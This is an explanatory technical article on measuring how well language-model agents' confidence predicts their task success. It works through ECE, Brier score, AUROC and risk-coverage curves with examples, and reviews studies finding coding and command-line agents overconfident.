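# Measuring the calibration of language model agents across domains and under correlated errors

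## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied this property for decades, and Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score for probability forecasts in a 1950 paper on checking weather forecasts. In recent years researchers have applied the same idea to language models, and lately to agents built on them. For an agent, the forecast is its estimate of its own chance of finishing a task.

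A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it computes a probability for every possible choice, given the text so far. An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, using tools and reading their results. For example, it might run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) represents the agent as a policy $a_t = \pi(h_t)$, a rule that maps the history $h_t$ to the next action $a_t$. The environment carries out the action and returns an observation, which becomes part of the history. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the task description to the final result.

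At the end of a trajectory a grader marks the attempt as a success or a failure. For code the grader may be a set of unit tests; for a factual question, a comparison with the known answer. If the agent also has a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, the score and the mark together make one trial. Grading whole attempts makes sense because, as *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, a single failed step often ruins a trajectory however confident the other steps were. Write $C$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y = 1$ for success and $Y = 0$ for failure. The agent is calibrated if

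$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that its confidence takes.

Calibration is a property of a population of trials. If an agent reports 0.9 confidence that it will complete a task and then fails, the failure doesn't show that 0.9 was wrong, since a calibrated agent fails one in ten such tasks. Only many trials at the same confidence can reveal miscalibration.

### One hundred tasks

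Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those succeed, a success rate of 0.70. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.5, and 18 succeed, a rate of 0.45. The success rate over all 100 tasks is 0.60.

A reliability diagram plots these success rates against confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. This agent's two points, (0.9, 0.70) and (0.5, 0.45), both fall below it, which indicates overconfidence. The point at 0.5 is only 0.05 below the diagonal, and two more successes would have put it on the line. The point at 0.9 is 0.20 below.

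The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it in its ideal form as $\mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(Y=1 \mid C) - C|\,\big]$, the average vertical distance from the diagonal. Real confidence scores rarely repeat exactly, so in practice one sorts the $N$ trials into $M$ bins of similar confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

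where $|B_m|$ is the number of trials in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ their success rate and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. For the 100 tasks this gives $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

The overconfidence gap drops the bins and keeps the sign. It is the mean confidence minus the success rate:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i).$$

The agent's mean confidence is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74$ and its success rate is 0.60, so the gap is also 0.14. The two measures agree here only because the agent is overconfident at both levels. If it had succeeded at 32 of the 40 tasks where its confidence was 0.5, its success rate would have been 0.74 and the gap zero, but the ECE would have been 0.24. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence of calibration, although a large gap is enough to show miscalibration.

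ECE has the same weakness on a smaller scale, within each bin. Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9, and half its tasks have a confidence of 0.82 and a success rate of 88%, while the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and a success rate of 82%. The ranking is backwards, but the bin adds no error to ECE because its mean confidence and overall success rate are both 0.85. The evaluator's choice of bins can also change the result. ECE estimates from few trials tend to be too high, and this bias matters more when trials depend on one another.

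### A forecaster that knows nothing

If the agent did the same 100 tasks with the same results but reported a confidence of 0.6 on every task, all the tasks would fall into one bin with a success rate of 0.60, and the ECE would be zero. The agent's confidence would be perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but useless for telling the tasks apart.

A classifier can have an ECE of zero even when its confidence scores carry no information about individual inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes achieving this by replacing a classifier's top probability on every input with its overall accuracy, which leaves its answers and accuracy unchanged. Even a model that is right on only 5% of questions has an ECE of zero if it always gives a confidence of 0.05. For this reason, *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which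 measured ECE across 41 models, warns against assuming that the best-calibrated model is the best model.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) sets a stricter target than calibration. An agent's confidence should be close to $P(Y = 1 \mid \tau)$, the probability of success given the whole trajectory $\tau$. An agent that hit this target exactly would also be calibrated, because averaging the true probabilities over all trajectories with confidence $c$ gives $c$. But a calibrated agent can miss the target. For example, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks is calibrated if it always reports 0.6, even though it ignores the trajectory.

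### Why the Brier score is proper and ECE is not

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. In the example, each of the 42 successes at 0.9 contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$, each of the 18 failures at 0.9 contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and each of the 40 tasks at 0.5 contributes 0.25 whatever its outcome. The sum is $0.42 + 14.58 + 10 = 25$, and dividing by the 100 tasks gives a score of 0.25. This is a poor score, because answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25 on any set of tasks.

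A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she really believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Say the true chance of success is $p$ and the forecaster reports $c$. Her expected score on the task is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the task, and she cannot change it. The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise.

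Expected calibration error (ECE) does not reward a forecaster for distinguishing likely successes from unlikely ones. In a large set of tasks where half have a true probability of success of 0.9 and half have 0.3, a forecaster who reports the true probability for each task has an ECE of zero, but so does one who reports 0.6 for every task. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.15 and 0.24. A developer who tunes a system to lower its ECE therefore gets no signal favoring the informed forecaster. On a finite sample, the uninformed forecaster will usually have a slightly lower ECE, because random variation in two separate bins adds up to more than random variation in one.

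*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), summarizing an analysis by Ferrer and Ramos, describes the defect differently: a perfectly calibrated model does not necessarily minimize ECE. This is true when ECE is estimated from a sample. With unlimited trials, a perfectly calibrated model does reach the minimum, but other models can reach it too.

The same analysis splits any strictly proper score into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, meaning how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. For the Brier score, with trials grouped by their exact confidence, the split is

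$$\text{BS} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}(c_g - \bar{y}_g)^2 \;+\; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bar{y}_g(1-\bar{y}_g),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$, $c_g$ its confidence and $\bar{y}_g$ its success rate. The left-hand sum is the cost of miscalibration. The right-hand sum is what would remain if each group's confidence matched its success rate, and it shrinks as the groups' success rates move toward 0 and 1.

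The two sums are 0.025 and 0.225 for the agent, and 0 and 0.24 for the constant forecaster. The agent's two levels carry information that improves its score by 0.015, but the levels are wrong, which worsens the score by 0.025. Its total is therefore 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster that uses no information about individual tasks.

This kind of miscalibration is easy to correct. Recalibration uses labelled trials to fit a function that maps raw confidence to observed success rates. Here it would turn 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.5 into 0.45, which would remove the miscalibration penalty and lower the Brier score to 0.225, below the constant forecaster's 0.24. The improvement is guaranteed on these 100 trials because the correction is fitted to them. Fresh trials are needed to test whether it holds on new tasks.

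### Ranking successes above failures

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures, whatever its numerical level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-}).$$

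Here $C^{+}$ is the confidence of a random success and $C^{-}$ that of a random failure. The example has 60 successes and 40 failures, which make 2,400 pairs. In $42 \times 22 = 924$ of these pairs, the success had confidence 0.9 and the failure had 0.5. Another $42 \times 18 + 18 \times 22 = 1{,}152$ pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is $(924 + 576)/2400 = 0.625$. A forecaster that always gives the same confidence ties every pair and has an AUROC of 0.5.

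Recalibration leaves the 0.625 untouched, because 0.70 and 0.45 stand in the same order as 0.9 and 0.5.

The risk-coverage curve shows what a ranking is worth to someone who can decline tasks. Accept only the trials whose confidence is at least $t$. Coverage is the share accepted, and risk is the failure rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge t]}.$$

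Accepting everything gives a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts coverage to 0.60 and risk to 0.30. With the constant forecaster, a user who wants to drop 40 tasks has to pick them at random and should expect the risk to stay at 0.40. Some papers plot the same information as accuracy against the share of tasks rejected.

| | Agent (0.9 and 0.5) | Constant 0.6 | Recalibrated agent (0.70 and 0.45) |
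|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 0.30 | 0.40 (expected) | 0.30 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) rates AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, because a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its AUROC. Which measure is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 4. Acting is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 0.8. The original agent assigns 60 tasks a confidence of 0.9 and attempts them; 42 succeed and 18 fail, so it loses 30 units ($42 - 18 \times 4 = -30$). The recalibrated agent and the constant forecaster both decline every task and lose nothing.

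Suppose instead that a failure loses 2, which lowers the break-even chance of success to two thirds. The original agent and the recalibrated one both act on the 60 better tasks and gain 6, while the constant forecaster does not act and gains nothing. The constant forecaster misses the gain because it cannot discriminate between tasks, whereas the harm in the earlier case, where a failure lost 4, came from bad calibration. Recalibration can correct bad calibration, given enough labelled trials, but it cannot make an agent able to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

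### Reading a published Brier score

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These are single questions rather than agent tasks, but the scoring works the same way.

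Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that it was not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is weak, because they call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated for its Brier score of 0.103, and Gemini's score is also 0.103. The Brier score also mixes calibration with discrimination, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. A better sign that accuracy and the quality of confidence can differ is the one human volunteer, who answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly and still scored 0.105.

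Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that. If it is right on 60% of the questions and always reports 0.6, it scores 0.24. The guesser is calibrated too, but she scores better because she is wrong three times in four, which makes her outcomes easier to predict. Brier scores can be compared fairly only between forecasters facing the same outcomes, or after subtracting the part that comes from the success rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is bad regardless, because always reporting 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

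### Who reports calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration matters in practice now because programs increasingly use a model's output without a person reading it first. In a chain where one model plans, another retrieves documents and a third acts, confidence is the signal for going ahead, asking the user or stopping. An overconfident mistake early in the chain becomes an input to every later step. They compare two models that would look the same in an accuracy table because each is right 90% of the time, but only one has low confidence in the 10% it gets wrong.

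Developers nevertheless publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, and found that none reported calibration. They present the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys some two dozen releases after GPT-4, from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4.6, along with models from Google, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, Cohere and Moonshot. None of the reports includes a calibration metric, though several give factual accuracy, which is a different quantity.

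Both reviews name OpenAI's GPT-4 report as the exception. It documented how calibration changed under reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that this stage and instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) generally hurt calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* evaluated 41 models on 500 examples from one dataset and found that instruction tuning did not generally hurt calibration. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 0.173 before tuning to 0.066 after it. One dataset and one way of extracting confidence cannot overturn the broader claim, but they are enough to show that a new model's calibration should be measured rather than guessed from how it was trained.

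System cards from September 2026, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model, do not fill the gap in the sections where a reader would look first. The factual hallucinations section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 counts correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test covering 41 topics. Mythos 5.1's net score, correct minus incorrect, is 0.57. It abstains less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

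Anthropic's net score is more informative than plain accuracy. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing always improves a model's expected score. Under the net score, guessing helps only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. But the counts behind the net score give only one point on a risk-coverage curve, at whatever threshold the model applies, and they don't show whether the model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates on conversations in which users had flagged factual mistakes, and it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy either.

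*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November card for the next model, which describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overrates how new a small variation on existing work is. This is not a measurement of calibration in the sense defined above, since it includes no probabilities or success rates, though it may well be a fair criticism of the model's judgment.

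## What an agent's confidence predicts, and when it is asked for

Suppose a coding agent is halfway through fixing a bug and reports a confidence of 0.7. That number could be the chance that its next edit is correct, the chance that this attempt will end with the tests passing, or the agent's success rate over many attempts at the same bug. To check confidence in a step, an evaluator needs a grade for every step. For confidence in the current attempt, she needs only its final grade. To check confidence in the task, she should run the agent on it many times, because a single attempt can't show whether the agent solves the task nine times in ten or half the time.

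### Why confidence in each step is not enough

Single steps are hard to grade. An agent searching a simulated kitchen for a mug can sensibly open any of several cupboards, and opening an empty one first is not an error. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scores an agent's confidence only against the outcome of the whole attempt.

Perfect grades for the steps would still leave a problem, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin. A task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, yet the agent completes the task half the time. Now let step 1 succeed on heads and step 2 on tails. The step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but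 the agent never completes the task. For any two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$P(Y_1 = 1, Y_2 = 1) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2),$$

so the product is off by exactly the covariance, which is 0.25 when the steps succeed together and −0.25 when one succeeds only if the other fails. The step confidences carry no information about it. The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the attempt, which is untrue of an agent that can read an error message and try again.

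*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* considers three alternatives to scoring a trajectory by the product of its step confidences: using the last, the mean or the lowest. If three steps had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, these scores would be 0.95, 0.82 and 0.60, and the product would be 0.51. At most one of these numbers can be the trajectory's chance of success, and calibrated step confidences give no reason to prefer any of them. An evaluator can avoid the choice by asking the agent directly how likely the whole attempt is to succeed.

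### Before, during and after an attempt

The best answer to that question depends on the information available. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write the target as

$$P(\text{success} \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is what the assessor can see when it gives its estimate. Before execution, $\mathcal{I}$ holds the task description and perhaps the files. During execution it also holds the steps so far, and after execution it holds the finished work. An estimate made beforehand covers any attempt the agent might make, while one made afterwards covers a particular attempt.

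Take a task that the agent solves in half its attempts. The best possible estimate beforehand is 0.5. Afterwards, an assessor able to spot every mistake would answer 0 or 1. Both assessors are calibrated, and the law of total expectation ties their answers together:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \mathcal{I}_{\text{before}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(Y = 1 \mid \mathcal{I}_{\text{after}}) \,\big|\, \mathcal{I}_{\text{before}}\big].$$

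An evaluator can check an experiment in two ways. First, a calibrated agent's mean confidence over a large set of tasks equals its success rate whenever the evaluator asks, so if the mean drifts during execution, the agent was miscalibrated at some point. Second, an ideal assessor separates successes from failures at least as well after execution as before, because it can always ignore the extra information. If a real assessor does worse after seeing the work, it is using the work badly.

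### Assessors that read their own model's patches

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software repositories. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. This assessor could read files and search the code and its history, but couldn't run the tests.

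Before execution, the assessor saw the task description and the untouched repository. During execution, it saw the attempt's record at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After execution, it saw the finished patch applied to the repository. In another version, the assessor saw the same patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving a number.

After execution, GPT-5.2-Codex's mean confidence was 73%, but it had succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

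| Model | When the assessor answered | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
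| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 you would get by always answering 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before execution averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

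The AUROC column suggests that the assessors ranked attempts slightly better before seeing the patch than after an ordinary review of it. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this to the assessor anchoring on a plausible patch. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before seeing the patch, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser is built on. After reading a sensible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

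The data can't establish this account, although it is plausible. The largest difference is for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 95% confidence intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 before execution and 0.42 to 0.67 after. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they are 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70. No single difference is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference is in the same direction for all three models. But if there were no real effect, three independent comparisons would all agree in direction a quarter of the time, and these three aren't independent because they share the same tasks.

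Mean confidence fell between the 25% and 75% marks of execution, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and judge the doubt uninformative, because mean confidence in attempts that later succeeded stayed within 5 points of mean confidence in those that failed. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence even fell further on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its confidence moved closer to the success rate but didn't get better at separating successes from failures. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Live monitoring couldn't use these checkpoints, because the total length of an attempt is unknown until it ends.

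### Does looking for bugs help?

All three models had a better ECE when told to look for bugs than when they reviewed the patch normally or made an estimate before execution. One patch, which failed, added a field to a list in Open Library, an online book catalog. The ordinary assessor gave it an 85% chance of success. The assessor looking for bugs found that later code would leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

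However, an assessor told to find fault might lower all its confidence estimates, which improves calibration when most attempts fail, even if the assessor is no better at telling successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on successes and on failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, a nearly uniform shift. For Gemini 3 Pro, it fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and for Claude Opus 4.5, by 8 and 16. Those two models may have judged better, though neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

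For GPT-5.2-Codex, recalibration alone worked better than the bug-finding prompt. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to success rate. Applied to the ordinary post-execution scores, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt.

The ECE of 0.01 is little evidence that the forecasts are useful, though. Because the AUROC is only 0.58, a well-fitted curve maps most tasks to about 0.35, which is nearly a constant forecast. On 100 new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about 4 points away from even a perfectly calibrated constant forecast, so the curve was most likely fitted to the same tasks used to compute the ECE.

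Taking the higher of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from before and after execution also improved discrimination but worsened calibration, giving the model its best AUROC, 0.68, and its worst ECE, 0.44. Consulting other models would not have helped much. Before execution, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the assessors looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

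In a test on 25 tasks, two models did not consistently rate their own patches higher than each other's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini 3 Pro also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher, by 19 points. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

### Agents that rate their own progress

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent for estimates instead of using outside assessors. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 70 tool calls per task. The agent estimated its chance of succeeding within the budget after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting.

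Every model was overconfident, but confidence moved in the opposite direction from the decline Kaddour and colleagues found. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less confident. Both directions are signs of miscalibration, but neither is a general property of agents, because the two experiments differ in their models, tasks and prompts, and in whether the assessor had done the work itself.

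Barkan and colleagues found that the final estimate had a significantly higher AUROC than the estimate after the first tool call for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The researchers had expected predictions to improve as the agents became familiar with a task. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they solved, and slowly but steadily on tasks they failed.

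A curve like this depends on how the evaluator treats attempts that have already ended. Barkan and colleagues carry each finished agent's last estimate forward, so the AUROC at step 40 still covers every task. Lin and colleagues define trajectory calibration over only the attempts still running at each step. Those attempts are unrepresentative, and their makeup changes as the step number rises. A paper that plots confidence quality against step number should state which rule it used, because the two can give different curves.

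Barkan and colleagues also collected confidence estimates before execution, on 1,140 short Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They used models without hidden reasoning, or set the reasoning budget to zero, because a model could otherwise solve the problem first and then rate its finished answer. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling the problems they would solve from those they would not.

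In another experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model saw the result of each contract it accepted. Every model could solve half the tasks but still predicted success more than half the time, even after seeing its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. The models' decisions generally fit their stated probabilities, so the bad decisions came mostly from overestimating the chance of success.

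### Thirty-two attempts at each task

These experiments compare each estimate made before execution with the outcome of a single attempt. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran 32 attempts per task in *Blind Spots*, which comes much closer to measuring the chance of success on any attempt. The 189 tasks came from two benchmarks of command-line work, OpenThoughts-TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model saw only the task description before giving its estimate.

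On one Terminal-Bench task, two models each gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, or 81%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small one, failed all 32 of its attempts, which bad luck could not explain if its chance of success had really been 88%.

All three models in the study were overconfident. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, the gap between estimated and actual success rates was 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B (a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work) and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Suvarna and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, because 32 attempts at the same task are not independent tests of calibration.

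They asked for five estimates per task and used the mean, $\bar{c}$. This helps the Brier score. For an outcome $y$ and estimates $c_1, \dots, c_5$,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(c_k - y)^2 = (\bar{c} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(c_k - \bar{c})^2.$$

The left side is the average score of single estimates. The mean of the five estimates improves on that score by the spread among them. An agent that gives only one estimate in deployment would therefore have a somewhat worse Brier score than the published one, but the same expected overconfidence gap.

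GLM-5.2 was released after the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and its gap is far smaller than the 34 to 55 points they found after execution. This is weak evidence of progress because GLM-5.2 solved 73% of its attempts on OpenThoughts-TBLite, so its gap there couldn't have exceeded 27 points. A model that reported 90% confidence on every task would have a gap of 17 points at that success rate and 55 points at a success rate of 35%. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the same tasks was 0.21, well below the 0.30 to 0.40 of the small models, but reporting 73% confidence every time would have scored about 0.20.

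### What a pooled AUROC can hide

An agent can get a high AUROC without being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same task. Suppose it attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, and succeeds nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It reports a confidence of 0.9 on every easy attempt and 0.1 on every hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. Among the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher confidence in 81, the same confidence in 18 and a lower one in 1. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90. Yet the agent's one failure on the easy task has the same confidence as its nine successes.

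When estimates are collected at every step, an agent can also score well just by lowering its confidence as it goes, if its failures run longer than its successes. For example, an agent might attempt a task twice, succeeding after 5 steps and failing after 30. Each time, its confidence starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.02 per step, whatever happens. Of the 150 ways to pair a step from the success with a step from the failure, the success has the higher confidence in 135 and the same confidence in 5, so the AUROC is 0.92.

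Hathidara separates these effects with four versions of AUROC. All four label each step with the final outcome of its attempt, but they differ in which steps they compare. The right-hand columns of this table show the results for the two examples.

| AUROC | What it compares | Confidence depends only on the task | Confidence depends only on the step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a success with any step of a failure | 0.90 | 0.92 |
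| Between-task | The same pairs, after replacing each confidence with the mean for its task | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Within-task | Successes and failures at the same task | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Depth-matched within-task | Successes and failures at the same task and the same step number | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The depth-matched version is the strictest. If $a_{s,t}$ is the AUROC among attempts at task $s$ that have reached step $t$, it is the average

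$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{(s,t) \in \mathcal{C}} a_{s,t},$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ contains the combinations of task and step that include at least one success and one failure. The within-task version likewise averages over tasks with both outcomes. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails drop out, which can leave very few.

The length of an attempt predicts success in real data too. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, in at most six steps. Attempts that ended in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and those that reached the limit succeeded 13% of the time. A score based on the final number of steps had an AUROC of 0.645, higher than the 0.591 of the agent's stated chance of success. That comparison is unfair because the final number of steps is unknown while an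 attempt is running and partly reveals the result. A fair baseline, which uses only the steps taken so far, had a lower AUROC than the agent (0.562) but also a lower calibration error (0.046 against 0.125).

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study in which every coding agent attempted every task, found that the link between trajectory length and failure reverses depending on whether one controls for the agent or for task difficulty. A confidence score that relies on length could therefore mislead on a new mix of agents and tasks.

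### What training an agent to predict success added

Hathidara used these measures to find out what an agent learns when training rewards it for good confidence estimates. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, in three text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). With each action, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The standard reward for a stated confidence $c$ was $1 - (c - Y)^2$, one minus its Brier score, where $Y$ is the attempt's outcome.

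In the first round Hathidara trained on recorded attempts, one per task, so only the pooled AUROC was available. He compared the agent's confidence with two alternatives. One was a regression on only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The other was token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Low entropy counted as high confidence.

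| Pooled AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of both removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Token entropy, trained | 0.660 | 0.399 | 0.430 |

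Training raised the AUROC of stated confidence in every environment, but on ALFWorld and TextWorld the regression still did better without using the agent's confidence. Step counting did not explain all of the gain. After Hathidara removed the part of confidence that step number and length could explain, the trained agent's confidence still discriminated to some extent, while the untrained agent's was near chance (0.534, 0.479 and 0.509).

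Before training, token entropy was a better predictor than stated confidence in all three environments, but training reversed this. Training made the model's token probabilities much more concentrated, cutting mean entropy on ALFWorld from 0.145 to 0.025. The model was often most certain of its tokens on steps from failed attempts. An entropy score that works for one version of a model may therefore stop working after further training.

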